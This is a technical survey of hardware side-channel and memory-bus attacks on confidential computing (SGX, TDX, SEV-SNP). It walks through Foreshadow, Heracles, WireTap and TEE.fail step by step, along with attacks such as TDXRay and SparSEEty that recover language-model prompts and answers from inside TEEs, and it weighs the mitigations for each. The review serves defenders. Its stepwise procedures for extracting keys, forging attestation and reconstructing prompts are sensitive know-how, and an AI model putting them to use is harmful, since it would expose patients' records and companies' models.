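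In the same month, Intel (2025) released an update to fix a predictable seed in the TDX module's random number generator, and rated the flaw low severity. The advisory doesn't name *TDXploit*, but it thanks the five researchers who wrote that paper, and a predictable seed would explain how they predicted the module's random choices. The first corrected versions are 1.5.16 and, for Xeon 6 processors, 2.0.8. A tenant who checked only for version 1.5.06 would accept a machine with the flaw.

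SGX has had a similar history. Its newer defence, AEX-Notify, loads the next instruction's data into the cache in advance, so that the instruction finishes too quickly for a timer to interrupt it. Dutly and colleagues got around this with simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which runs two programs on one core at the same time. Their second program measured how busy the core was to tell whether the enclave was still in its defensive routine. In a benchmark of short memory-dependent instructions, they could stop after exactly one instruction only 45% of the time. For a secret that stays the same, they repeated the run and averaged the counts. In another variant, they extracted an ECDSA key even though its nonces change with every signature. Imprecise stepping is evidently enough for these attacks, which weakens the case for defences that only add noise.

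### The power side channel

The electricity a processor uses depends slightly on the data it handles. An attacker can exploit this without a physical meter because software can read the processor's energy use through an interface called RAPL, but the readings are coarse and noisy. PowerHooK, an attack from Graz University of Technology, amplifies the signal by making the processor speculatively repeat the same piece of the victim's code. Although PowerHooK uses transient execution, it is still a side channel because it infers data from power readings.

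AMD (2026) acknowledged in August that PowerHooK can extract secrets such as bytes of an AES key from SEV-SNP guests. AMD considers the attack another way of exploiting known weaknesses, and points out that an SEV-SNP setting restricts or disables the hypervisor's access to RAPL. The operator controls this setting, so it helps the hospital only if the hospital can check it. SEV-SNP's attestation report records the setting, and the hospital's software should refuse a server that leaves RAPL on.

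### Transient execution and Foreshadow

A processor guesses the results of some checks and continues before they finish, then discards the work if a guess was wrong. Programs never see the discarded results, but *Transient-Execution Attacks* describes how an attacker can perform almost any operation on a secret in the short period before the processor discards the work. These operations can change the state of the hardware, and some of the changes, such as those to which lines are in the cache, remain afterwards.

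Foreshadow, which researchers published in August 2018, used this to read the memory of SGX enclaves. Data from an enclave is in clear text in the L1 cache, the small cache closest to each core. The attack worked as follows:

1. The attacker, who controlled the operating system, marked an enclave page as absent and then tried to read a byte from it.
2. The processor should have stopped there. But until the fault took effect, it used the address left in the page table to fetch the byte from the L1 cache.
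3. The attacker's next instructions ran transiently with that byte. They used its value to choose one of 256 lines in the attacker's own memory, and loaded that line.
4. The processor raised the fault and discarded the byte, but the loaded line remained in the cache.
5. The attacker timed a read of all 256 lines. The number of the fast one was the value of the byte.

The last step of a transient execution attack is an ordinary cache side channel, which is largely why people confuse the two kinds of attack. The attacker uses the channel to extract data that the processor has already exposed. This does not require a flaw in the enclave's own code.

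The researchers also extracted the keys that SGX used to sign attestation reports. With such a key, an attacker could make a fake enclave look genuine to a remote user. Intel released new microcode, the updatable instructions inside a processor, that clears the L1 cache when a core leaves an enclave. It also changed the design of later chips.

### SKYFALL

In November 2026, a team from ETH Zurich and Google disclosed *SKYFALL*, an attack of this kind on AMD processors. It extends Transient Scheduler Attacks, a group of AMD processor flaws made public in July 2025. According to the server manufacturer MiTAC Computing, AMD discovered those flaws while investigating a report from Microsoft.

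The address a program reads determines which set of the L1 cache the processor looks in, but not which way. Checking all the ways would take time and energy, so AMD's way predictor predicts the way by comparing a short hash of the address, called a micro-tag, with the micro-tags of the lines in the set. Different addresses can have the same micro-tag, so the processor may be working with the wrong data until it has compared the full address.

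Earlier attacks used micro-tags computed from the virtual addresses that programs use. SKYFALL showed that the processor also computes micro-tags from physical addresses during certain privileged operations or when it uses its own internal memory. An attacker can therefore choose a virtual address with the same micro-tag as a protected line. A read from that address briefly selects the protected data, which the attacker recovers by timing instructions.

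The protected data has to be in the cache first. A hypervisor can put it there by making a confidential VM fail to start. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the processor loads part of the VM's saved state into the cache before the start fails. The processor then skips the usual cleanup, and the hypervisor can read what is left.

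The team used this method to recover a guest's saved register values and, from a test VM, a disk-encryption key. In the hospital example, the model company's weights are on an encrypted disk that the operator can copy. With the key, the operator could decrypt the copy and obtain the model.

The second result was easier to obtain in the test than it would be in practice, because the team changed the guest's kernel, the core of its operating system, to pause while the key was in the registers. A company that checks a measurement covering the kernel should not release its disk key to such a guest. The team says a real attacker could instead single-step an unmodified guest until the key reached the registers. This is plausible because single-stepping on SEV-SNP is well established, but the reported test did not include it.

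*SKYFALL* also describes how to recover decrypted microcode updates and the protected memory that a server's firmware uses. AMD assigned the flaw CVE-2026-40671 and listed corrected microcode dated August 12. It planned to send platform firmware to server manufacturers in November and to fix embedded chips later. In the example, the operator has to get the update from the server's manufacturer. The hospital and the model company have to wait for it and then check that the attestation report shows the new microcode version.

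### Microcode and multithreading

Microcode updates are the main remedy for transient execution attacks. Tenants don't have to change any software, but they depend on the operator to install the updates. An update may also block only the attack route that researchers first found. SKYFALL, for example, combined its new finding with gaps in AMD's existing mitigations for Transient Scheduler Attacks. Some updates also slow the machine because they clear a cache, which then has to be refilled.

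Turning off SMT stops an attacker from running on the same core as the victim at the same time, which removes the measurement that Dutly and colleagues relied on. Each core then runs one thread instead of two, which reduces the server's capacity by an amount that depends on the software. The hypervisor can still alternate with the guest on one core, monitor caches that several cores share and trigger page faults. It can also turn SMT back on, so a tenant who wants it off should check the attestation report, which shows the setting on SEV-SNP.

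### Constant-time and data-oblivious code

Constant-time code closes most side channels because the instructions it executes and the memory it accesses don't depend on secret data. In the example with key 1011, a constant-time program would call the functions on both A and B for every bit. It would then select the result it needs with arithmetic, for instance *b·x* + (1 − *b*)·*y*, where *b* is the secret bit and *x* and *y* are the two results. The hypervisor would record the same pages and the same number of instructions for any key. However, the program does more work because it always computes both results.

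Wilke and colleagues overstate the protection for confidential VMs when they say that code with these properties, though hard to write, defeats all known side-channel attacks. In addition to constant-time algorithms, AMD recommends ones that resist power analysis. *Obelix* finds constant-time code particularly vulnerable to the ciphertext side channel on AMD processors, in which the host watches encrypted memory for repeated values. A compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, can also reintroduce a branch that the programmer removed. Careful handling of branches also does not protect a key that the processor exposes through transient execution.

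In data-oblivious programming, whole algorithms and data structures follow the rule that memory accesses must not depend on secrets. More precisely, any two inputs of the same length must produce access patterns that an attacker with realistic computing power can't tell apart, though the length itself remains visible.

The simplest way to look up one patient among 10,000 without revealing which is to read all 10,000 records and keep the right one. This is slow for a large table. Oblivious RAM, which Goldreich and Ostrovsky introduced, avoids the full scan by making extra reads and writes and regularly shuffling the data. An observer sees how many operations took place but not which records they concerned. It works for any program but still adds a lot of overhead, so researchers design oblivious versions of particular algorithms.

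*TENNOR* (Qu, Ateniese and colleagues, 2026) trains neural networks with very wide layers on a CPU inside TDX. Such training usually saves time by updating only the neurons most relevant to each input, but the choice of neurons reveals something about the input. TENNOR finds and updates these neurons obliviously. It trained between 13 and 470 times faster than a version that used a standard oblivious RAM, and cut one run from 208 hours to about 26 minutes. Both versions are oblivious, so these figures don't measure the slowdown relative to unprotected training.

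TENNOR also treats the positions of the non-zero inputs as public. If each input stood for a diagnosis, with a 1 for each one a patient has, those positions would reveal which conditions the patient has. Qu and colleagues describe an extra stage that would hide the positions by processing every input, including the zeros, and estimate that it would add at most 0.07% to the running time. Even with this stage, they claim obliviousness only for the algorithm, because a compiler may change the program, and they exclude attacks that use power or timing.

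## Repeating ciphertext and devices on the memory bus

Constant-time and data-oblivious code hides which instructions a program runs and which addresses it uses. But the program still has to write its secrets to memory and rely on the hardware to encrypt them. On current AMD and Intel servers, that encryption is deterministic, so writing the same value to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Anyone who can watch the ciphertext over time can tell when a value repeats, and can sometimes work out what it is.

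For years, the hypervisor on SEV-SNP could detect repeating ciphertext because AMD let it read guests' encrypted memory. AMD's newest processors can block this access, but they don't stop a person from reading the ciphertext with a device on the memory bus, and neither do Intel's.

### Why server memory encryption is deterministic

The original SGX did not have this weakness. It kept a version number for each 64-byte block of memory and changed the number at every write. *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024) gives the formula as

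*C* = *P* ⊕ AES(address ‖ version),

where *P* is the plaintext, *C* is the ciphertext and ‖ joins two numbers end to end. The symbol ⊕ (xor) compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. Because the version changes each time, writing the same value twice produces two unrelated ciphertexts.

The version numbers take up 64 bits per block, an eighth as much space as the data. SGX also needed a tree of checks over them, with its top inside the processor, so that an attacker could not reset them. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025) explains why Intel dropped the tree on servers. Each extra level multiplies the memory the tree can protect by eight, so going from 512 megabytes to a terabyte would take about four more levels. The processor may have to fetch entries from several levels for a single memory access, which uses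 bandwidth. Keeping more of the tree inside the processor would avoid some of the extra levels, but the protected memory would then grow only in proportion to the added storage.

Intel therefore dropped the tree from its server design, leaving only a small encryption delay on each memory access. Johnson and colleagues acknowledged when Intel first published their paper in 2021 that the encryption in this design protects data only against an attacker who sees the ciphertext once.

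Intel's servers now use a mode of AES called XTS, and AMD's use a close relative called XEX. Engineers originally designed XTS for storage devices, where a thief usually gets a single copy of the ciphertext. Both modes encrypt each 16-byte block as

*C* = *E*(*P* ⊕ *T*) ⊕ *T*,

where *E* is AES with the virtual machine's key. *T*, the tweak, is a number that the hardware derives from the block's physical address. The tweak makes equal values at different addresses look different. But nothing in the formula changes with time, so as long as the key and the address stay the same, the same *P* always gives the same *C*.

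### A dictionary for one byte

Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that the hardware encrypts one byte at a time. The model server in the hospital example goes through a list of patients and stores each one's triage code at address A, with 1 for urgent and 2 for routine. The tweak at A is 5, and under this machine's key the cipher turns 4 into 156 and 7 into 46. The two codes then encrypt as follows:

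*C*(1) = *E*(1 ⊕ 5) ⊕ 5 = *E*(4) ⊕ 5 = 156 ⊕ 5 = 153

*C*(2) = *E*(2 ⊕ 5) ⊕ 5 = *E*(7) ⊕ 5 = 46 ⊕ 5 = 43

An observer who knows neither the key nor the tweak sees 153, 43, 153, 153, 43 at address A. The first, third and fourth patients evidently have the same code. If the observer also knows that the first patient was urgent, 153 must mean 1. There are only two possible codes, so 43 must mean 2, and the observer can read the code of every later patient. For a variable that uses all the values of a byte, the full dictionary has 256 entries.

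The dictionary is valid only for this address, and only until the virtual machine restarts with a new key. At an address with tweak 6, for example, code 1 would encrypt to *E*(7) ⊕ 6 = 40.

In real memory, the byte shares its 16-byte block with 15 others. If the other bytes stay constant, the block still has at most 256 ciphertexts, so the method still works. But if one of them is a counter that increases with every patient, the ciphertext never repeats, so a simple dictionary fails.

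### Attacks from the hypervisor

*CIPHERLEAKS* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used repeating ciphertext to attack SEV from software. Whenever a guest stops running, the processor encrypts the guest's registers and saves them at the same address. A malicious hypervisor could interrupt the guest repeatedly, compare the saved ciphertexts and build a dictionary of register values. The researchers recovered RSA and ECDSA keys from OpenSSL, even though its code was constant-time. AMD rated the flaw medium severity and assigned it CVE-2020-12966. AMD's fix mixes a random value into the registers before the processor saves them.

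That fix covered only the saved registers. In *A Systematic Look at Ciphertext Side Channels on AMD SEV-SNP*, Li, Wilke and colleagues found that any page of a guest's memory, including the working memory of ordinary programs, can leak in the same way.

Constant-time code is especially exposed, as *Zebrafix* (2025) shows with a common building block, the conditional swap. Cryptographic code often swaps two values, *a* and *b*, only if a secret bit is 1. A constant-time version always reads and writes both values, so its timing and addresses don't depend on the bit. But if the bit is 0, the program writes back the values that were already there, and the ciphertext stays the same. When the values differ, the ciphertext therefore changes only if the bit is 1, and an observer can read the bit without a dictionary.

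Programmers can prevent this by changing the data at each write, by masking it with a random number or, as in *Zebrafix*, interleaving it with other values that change. AMD has published guidance of this kind for guest software, especially cryptographic code. These methods slow programs down, and developers have to rebuild the software to use them. They protect applications but not the operating system's kernel, which handles many of the same secrets.

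### Heracles

A dictionary attack needs values that repeat at one address. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) removed this limit by exploiting the hypervisor's ability to move a guest's pages. Operators move pages for good reasons, such as joining scattered pieces of memory into larger regions. Ciphertext copied to an address with a different tweak would decrypt to nonsense, so the hypervisor has the PSP, AMD's security microcontroller, decrypt the page and encrypt it again for the new address. The guest cannot detect this.

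The attack uses these moves to test guesses about a secret:

1. The hypervisor records the ciphertext of the block that holds the secret, at address A.
2. It sends the guest a network packet containing a guess. The guest stores the packet in its own encrypted memory, as it would any other packet.
3. The hypervisor has the PSP move the secret's page elsewhere and move the packet's page to A.
4. The hardware has now encrypted the guess with the same key and tweak as the secret. If the ciphertexts match, the guess was right.

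Cryptographers call this a chosen-plaintext attack, because the attacker chooses what the system encrypts. A 16-byte block has 2¹²⁸ possible values, far too many to try, but programs often write a secret one byte at a time. Sudo, a Linux command that asks for a password, places each typed character in a buffer full of zeros. After the first character, the block contains one unknown byte and 15 zeros, so finding that byte takes at most 256 guesses. Each later byte also takes at most 256 guesses once the earlier ones are known, so the whole block takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096.

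Schlüter and colleagues recovered a random byte in 1.3 seconds on average and a 16-character password in about 6.5 seconds. They also recovered a web session cookie, a secret exponent from the cryptographic library mbedTLS, and text that a user typed into a command shell. A counter next to the secret did not prevent recovery when they could predict the counter and include it in the guess.

The most important result for the model company concerns disk encryption, because in the example the disk key would unlock the weights. Linux copies this key into a zeroed buffer, which is the condition the attack needs. The researchers learned this by reading the kernel's code. They tested the attack only on memory copies of their own, so they did not show a complete theft of a disk key.

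*Relocate-Vote* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also used page moves, exposing values that occur often in memory and leaking information about a language model's tokens, the pieces of text it processes. HyperTheft, covered in the next section, uses repeating ciphertext to target a model's weights.

Schlüter and colleagues reported Heracles to AMD in January 2025. In May, AMD published a specification that lets a system restrict page moves. AMD described this as a feature update, not a fix for the attack. The restriction needs only new firmware, but it makes memory harder for the operator to manage. The researchers could not determine whether it also covers a separate engine in AMD's processors, off by default, that can move encrypted pages.

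### Ciphertext hiding

AMD's more general defense is ciphertext hiding, available from Zen 5 processors onward. SEV-SNP originally checked only the hypervisor's writes to guest memory. With ciphertext hiding on, the hardware also checks the hypervisor's reads, so the hypervisor no longer sees the ciphertext. According to Schlüter and colleagues, this completely stops Heracles and other software attacks based on ciphertext.

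Schlüter and colleagues tried to enable the feature in 2025 on a Zen 5 processor that advertised support, but the firmware would not start SEV-SNP. They warned that the feature might be slow but could not measure its speed. By 2026, the AMD SEV-SNP primer described it as available on current processors and said that a guest can require it. The hospital and the model company should require it, because older processors lack it and an operator can leave it off on newer ones.

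TDX already blocked such reads, but its encryption is still deterministic, and it lets the hypervisor have pages moved. Schlüter and colleagues therefore suggest that an attacker who can read the memory bus may be able to use Heracles against TDX, and against SEV-SNP with ciphertext hiding.

### WireTap

Restrictions on what software can read do not protect the wires between the processor and its memory modules. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues attached a device to these wires and recorded the unencrypted memory addresses that an enclave accessed (*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*). They did not use the encrypted data. Their equipment cost around $170,000, so defenders of TEEs could argue that the attack was too expensive to worry about.

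In autumn 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue made public WireTap, an attack that cost about $1,000. They placed a passive interposer under a DDR4 memory module in an Intel server and connected it to a logic analyzer, an instrument that records digital signals. According to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), they slowed the bus to 1,333 million transfers per second so that the analyzer could keep up. DDR4 server memory commonly runs at more than twice that speed.

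The researchers then wrote known values to memory and recorded the ciphertext that each produced on the bus. They used this dictionary to recover the private key of the quoting enclave, which signs SGX attestation reports. They could then sign false reports that a customer could not distinguish from real ones.

WireTap's interposer worked only with DDR4, and TDX servers use DDR5. Keysight's 22 October article reported Intel's view that TDX's optional integrity mode mitigates the underlying flaw. That is true of attacks that alter memory, but WireTap only reads it, which authentication codes can't detect.

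### TEE.fail

Six days later the same universities published *TEE.fail*, which extended WireTap's attack from DDR4 to DDR5 memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues again spent less than $1,000. They bought second-hand parts and outdated logic analyzers, and assembled the interposer with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They also had to slow the memory, according to Daily Security Review's *TEE.Fail Attack Undermines Confidential Computing on Intel, AMD, and NVIDIA CPUs*. One version of the equipment fits in a 17-inch briefcase.

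The researchers tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 servers. Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as the platforms concerned.

The interposer attack requires control of the host's software as well as physical access. An Intel server needs at least eight memory modules to enable SGX or TDX, and the interposer could watch only one channel of one module. The researchers worked out how the server distributes addresses among the modules, then changed the operating system so that the data they wanted went to the watched one. They also flushed the processor's caches to force this data onto the bus, and used page faults to pause the enclave at the right moments. An outside thief would find it difficult to get both physical access and control of the software, but the server's owner has both.

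The target was again an ECDSA signature. As the previous section explained, anyone who learns the secret nonce *k* behind a signature can calculate the private key. To compute a signature quickly, a program handles *k* a few bits at a time. It prepares a table with one entry for each possible group of bits, for instance 16 entries for groups of four, and then fetches the entry for each group in turn. The researchers built a dictionary of the table's encrypted entries. They matched each fetched entry against the dictionary to learn each group of bits, and so recovered all of *k* from a single signing operation.

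The researchers used this to extract the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) from Intel machines. Intel certifies a separate PCK for each server, and the PCK certifies the keys that sign attestation reports for both SGX and TDX. The servers had Intel's "UpToDate" status, which means that all current security updates were installed. With the PCK, the researchers could certify their own signing keys and forge any SGX or TDX report.

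The researchers recovered signing keys from OpenSSL inside a confidential VM with ciphertext hiding enabled. In the hospital example, the equivalent is the private key that identifies the model server. The researchers did not extract AMD's attestation key, which AMD keeps inside the PSP.

### What the stolen keys made possible

Chuang and colleagues tried the attack on copies of real services. BuilderNet, a network that assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions, relies on TDX to keep its operators from seeing pending trades. With a forged report, a dishonest operator could obtain the network's secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection. Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its data inside SGX, shares one master key among its nodes. The researchers obtained this master key by reading a node's private key directly from its enclave. They did not use the attestation keys, so better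 protection for those keys would not have prevented the attack.

The demonstration closest to the hospital's situation used dstack, a toolkit for running applications in TDX with Nvidia GPUs. The researchers ran two applications, one of them a chat interface for a language model, without a TEE. They forged the TDX report with a stolen key. For the GPU, they presented a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer, which worked because Nvidia's report did not identify the virtual machine using the GPU. They did not break the GPU's protection or need to own a GPU. A hospital that checked both reports would have accepted the server and sent its patient records to a machine whose owner could read them.

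### Why one key matters beyond one machine

Each Intel server has its own key, so a stolen key identifies only one processor. But a customer who receives a report signed with it cannot tell that the key was stolen. An attacker can buy one server, extract its key at home, and then impersonate a TDX machine from any other computer, which Keysight calls "Break Once, Run Everywhere". Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, notes that this computer could have another manufacturer's processor. He says the physical attack takes three minutes, after which the attacker never has to reconnect the device.

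This weakens the argument that locked data centres make physical attacks unlikely. Even if guards protect the hospital's real server at a large cloud provider, an attacker who can divert the hospital's connection to a fake server can tamper with that machine instead. AMD's better-protected attestation key doesn't solve the problem, because even a genuine report doesn't show whether the server is in an attacker's home.

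Customers can limit which machines they accept. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) proposes that the organization running a server sign a certificate for its processor's unique identifier, which the customer then compares with the identifier in the attestation evidence. A report forged with a key stolen from another processor fails because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to the processor it came from, which the organization has not certified. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on TDX. Secret Network made a similar change after WireTap and now admits only nodes from an approved list. Neither measure helps if the attacker can reach an approved machine.

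### The price of randomized encryption

The underlying fix is to make the ciphertext change at every write, as the original SGX did. A server with a terabyte of memory would need about 125 gigabytes for version numbers, at 64 bits for every 64-byte block, plus space for the tree that protects them. The processor would also have to read and update the version numbers as it used the data. Schlüter and colleagues considered a fresh random tweak for every 16-byte block and estimated that writing the tweaks to memory would at least halve the memory controller's performance. That would be a serious slowdown for language models, whose speed is often limited by how fast memory can supply their weights, although a model that runs mainly on a GPU depends less on the server's own memory.

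Some researchers think the overhead could be lower. *Secure Scattered Memory* reports that its design, which splits data into shares, prevents the replay of old data and runs 10% slower than AES-XTS. Intel told Goodin that fuller protection against physical attacks on memory would significantly raise the cost of owning a server, and that it was still looking for a better balance.

AMD and Intel treat bus attacks as out of scope, and existing servers will not get a fix for them. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption engine. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes. Battering RAM and DDRop, covered in a later section, alter bus traffic instead of only reading it.

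Software can protect small secrets in the meantime. *TEE.fail* suggests storing a 64-bit counter beside every 64 bits of sensitive data, so that each 16-byte block is half data and half counter. The counter starts at a random value, which also prevents an attacker from predicting it as in Heracles. Data stored this way takes twice the space. The model company could accept that for its disk key and its server's private key, but hardly for all the memory its inference software uses.

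## How language models leak from inside a TEE

The attacks in the last two sections mostly recovered cryptographic keys. Attackers can also target the text a language model processes, because several steps of inference read memory at addresses that depend on that text. A host that can observe those addresses may recover the hospital's patient records without decrypting anything.

### Which steps depend on the text

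When the hospital sends a record, the model server processes it in four stages:

1. Tokenization splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a number for each.
2. The embedding lookup uses each number to fetch a row from a table. The row is a list of values that represents the token inside the model.
3. The model's layers transform these lists, mostly by matrix multiplication, and produce the number of the next token.
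4. Detokenization looks up that number to get a piece of the answer. The server repeats stages 2 to 4 for each new token.

Stages 1, 2 and 4 are table lookups, and each token has its own entry in the table. Anyone who sees which entry the server reads can therefore learn the token.

Dense matrix multiplication is different. Each output is a sum over all the inputs,

*y*ⱼ = Σᵢ *x*ᵢ*W*ᵢⱼ,

so the server reads every weight in *W* in the same order, whatever *x* contains. Two records with the same number of tokens produce much the same sequence of addresses, even if one concerns a broken wrist and the other a cancer diagnosis. As Jo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SparSEEty*, point out, researchers traditionally thought that language models resisted side channels for this reason.

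Two optimizations remove this regularity. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. With activation sparsity, the server skips weights it would multiply by zero. In both cases, the text determines which weights the server reads.

### TDXRay

Hornetz and colleagues built TDXRay to exploit the lookup in stage 1. They attacked llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models, inside a TDX virtual machine. llama.cpp keeps its vocabulary in a hash map. A hash function turns a piece of text into a bucket number. Each bucket is a chain of entries scattered through memory, which the program follows until it finds the matching entry.

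In one example, "Hello" belongs to bucket 2,813. The program reads the entry for "PAINT", which doesn't match, then reads the entry for "Hello" and stops. A host that knows where these entries are can see the two reads and conclude that the program looked up "Hello".

The host first uses page faults to find out which page the program read. Each page holds about 59 vocabulary entries, so to narrow this down, the host checks which 64-byte lines of the page are in the cache. The host can't read the data, but Hornetz and colleagues found that an attempted read takes longer if the guest has recently used that line. A more reliable version puts the read inside a hardware transaction, a group of operations that the processor either completes or cancels as a whole. The processor cancels the transaction if the guest has left the line in that core's L1 cache. The host also watches a page that the program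 uses after every lookup to tell where one lookup ends and the next begins.

Before it can interpret any of this, the host has to find the vocabulary in memory. The operating system scatters the pages unpredictably, but for a given vocabulary each entry always has the same position within its page. Finding one token on a page therefore locates all the others on it. For Llama 3.2, this reduces the search from 128,256 tokens to 2,175 pages. For each page, the attacker picks a token that should be on it and sends the server three prompts:

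1. the token repeated about 10 times;
2. the same token repeated about 20 times;
3. a different token repeated about 10 times.

The program should read the right page twice as often for the second prompt as for the first, and not at all for the third. About three pages usually fit this pattern, and the order in which the program reads them identifies the right one. Some prompts work for two tokens, so the whole search needs about 4,000 prompts. The search took roughly 10 seconds per page, or six hours in total, and was almost perfectly accurate. The result stays valid until the server process restarts.

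After this search, the attacker needs to observe each prompt only once. A 64-byte line can contain parts of two entries, but the hash function is public, so the attacker can often tell which entry belongs to the bucket the program was searching. While deciding how to split the text, the tokenizer also looks up many fragments, such as "Pl", "le" and "ea" for "Please". These lookups clutter the raw output, but it still includes unbroken runs that spell out the prompt. Hornetz and colleagues used another language model, GPT5-nano, to pick out those runs.

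### How much TDXRay recovered

The researchers tested 500 single-sentence questions from a public dataset. They scored each result as 1 − *d*/*L*, where *d* is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other and *L* is the length of the longer text. In a second test, they used 500 invented personal profiles, each with a name, address, email address, US Social Security number and credit card details. A profile item counted only if the raw output contained it exactly.

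| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of questions | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered exactly, out of 500 | 287 | 316 |
| Questions less than 50% similar, out of 500 | 26 | 14 |
| Average time to tokenize a question under attack | 62.1 ms | 346 ms |
| Profiles with the Social Security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Profiles with card number, expiry date and security code all recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |

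The similarity score weights all characters equally, so a dose of "10 mg" that came out as "70 mg" would score 80%, although a doctor would consider it badly wrong. The profile test, however, counted trivial errors as failures, such as a slash in place of the period in "Ave.". The profiles resemble the top of a patient record, so their results are probably the better guide for the hospital.

Hornetz and colleagues used a simpler setup than a commercial service would. They wrote a small victim program around llama.cpp and ran it in a virtual machine with one virtual processor. Both models had only 1 billion parameters, but model size should matter little because the tokenizer doesn't use the weights, and a larger model with the same vocabulary would have the same table. Heavy traffic could matter more, since a busy server tokenizes several users' prompts at once and the traces might mix. Both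 tests also assumed that the attacker had already found the vocabulary.

The attacker must also know the vocabulary and be able to send prompts. Most private models are fine-tuned versions of public ones and keep the public vocabulary, so the attacker can easily get it. Building a vocabulary from scratch would block the attack as described, but Hornetz and colleagues consider this rare. The need to send prompts helps the hospital if its server accepts them only from the hospital's own staff, but not if the operator can open an account with the model company and reach the same server process.

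The leak remains when the model runs on a GPU, because tokenization usually stays on the CPU, which then passes the token numbers to the GPU. The attack needs no access to the GPU or the weights. Hornetz and colleagues tested the attack only with the whole model on a CPU, but the tokenizer would make the same lookups on a GPU server.

### Embedding and detokenization attacks

Researchers have attacked the other two lookups only outside a TEE. Adiletta and Sunar (2025), in *Spill The Beans*, targeted the embedding table with a program that ran on the same processor as the victim. It removed selected rows from the cache, then timed how long each took to read. A fast read meant the model had just used that row. A large model quickly pushes rows out of the cache, so the more tokens the program monitored, the more of them it missed.

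Adiletta and Sunar recovered 80% to 90% of an API key (a secret string that one program uses to identify itself to another) from a single observation. For English text, they recovered up to 40% of the tokens. API keys were easier to recover because they use a limited set of tokens, so the attacking program had fewer rows to watch.

Their attack requires the attacker and the victim to share one physical copy of the table. A confidential VM's private memory isn't shared, so the attack would not work there unchanged. But a malicious host can also use page faults. In a model that represents each token with 4,096 two-byte values, each row fills two whole pages, so page faults alone should reveal which row the server used. This applies only if the table is in CPU memory. Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026), in *Detokenization Leaks*, note that when the whole model fits on a GPU, the table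 is normally stored there too.

Weiss and colleagues attacked detokenization instead, because it runs on the CPU even when the model is on a GPU. They used ordinary laptops and desktops, with the attacking program on the same core as the language model. The program watched the tokenizer's shared code to detect when the server was about to look up a token, then measured activity in the 64 sets of the L1 cache.

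Roughly 500 to 2,000 tokens share each set, depending on the model's vocabulary size, and a classifier identifying tokens from single measurements was right less than 1% of the time. The researchers therefore sorted the measurements into 64 groups and trained a language model to turn sequences of groups into likely text. On a dataset of medical conversations, an AI judge rated 60% to 93% of the reconstructed answers as equivalent in meaning to the originals, depending on the machine, software and model.

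These figures overstate the attack's success. On a dataset of general conversations, the judge accepted a reconstruction that replaced "Fibromyalgia and Chronic Fatigue Syndrome" with "Cyanobacteria and fungi". Most of the tests also combined recorded cache measurements with existing texts rather than running the attack live. In a live test on OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, the success rate for the first part of an answer was 30%, compared with 62% in the corresponding controlled test.

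A hypervisor would have some advantages over this attacker, since it can pause the guest at chosen moments and check individual cache lines. Hornetz and colleagues say that TDXRay could easily be adapted to steal answers as well as prompts. The hospital should therefore treat both prompts and answers as exposed, though the evidence for prompts is much stronger.

### Sparse models and expert routing

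SparSEEty, from August 2026, recovers both prompts and answers from inside a TDX virtual machine. Jo and colleagues attacked PowerInfer, a serving program that exploits activation sparsity. Each layer of the model has thousands of neurons, each with its own list of weights, and PowerInfer skips the list of any neuron whose value is zero. In most of the models they tested, one list takes up 8 kilobytes, or two pages, so a page fault shows whether the neuron was active.

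The attacker finds these pages without sending any prompts. The server loads the model's weights from a disk that the host provides, so the host can see which parts of the disk the guest requests. The host then uses page faults to follow the data from a shared buffer to the guest's private memory. Jo and colleagues argue that disk encryption alone would not prevent this, because encryption leaves the file's layout unchanged.

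Watching every neuron in the first layer slowed the server by 33% to 114%, which a user might notice. Jo and colleagues therefore chose up to 100 neurons whose combined activity best distinguishes tokens. Different tokens often share a pattern, although 15 neurons could in theory distinguish 2¹⁵ = 32,768 tokens, slightly more than the smallest vocabulary they tested. To choose between tokens that share a pattern, the attacker runs a copy of the model on the text recovered so far and picks the most probable next token that matches the observed pattern.

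With 100 neurons, the reconstructions scored above 0.95 on BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1. This held for five models of roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters and five datasets, one of them medical. The slowdown was between 3.7% and 7.2%. With fewer neurons, the errors were plausible enough that an attacker would have no obvious reason to doubt them, because the search favours likely text. In one example with 40 neurons, "19 April 1984" became "19 April 2001".

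The attacker needs the model's weights, but the public weights can be enough even when a company has fine-tuned the model privately. Jo and colleagues tested five models with small private additions, called LoRA adapters, that the attacker did not have. By watching 200 neurons, they scored at least 0.98 on four of the models. On the fifth, OPT-6.7b, they scored 0.91 by watching 400. A model that the company trained from scratch and kept secret would be safer, although an attacker who could send it prompts might learn its patterns that way.

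SparSEEty works only on servers that skip inactive neurons. Two of the five models don't naturally produce many zeros, so the researchers modified PowerInfer to drop the smallest half of the values. Running the whole model on a GPU also defeats the attack, but some servers keep rarely active neurons on the CPU to save GPU memory. When Jo and colleagues left only the less active half on the CPU, they still recovered the text perfectly from three models using 50 neurons, but the score for OPT-6.7b fell to 0.03.

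Expert routing leaks in a similar way. Weiss and colleagues describe MoEcho, an attack by Ding and colleagues that infers prompts and reconstructs answers from a model's choice of experts. The attack observed that choice through GPU performance counters or memory pages shared with the victim, again on ordinary machines. An expert's weights fill many pages, so page faults should also reveal the choice in a confidential VM that keeps its experts in CPU memory.

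### KV caches stored outside the boundary

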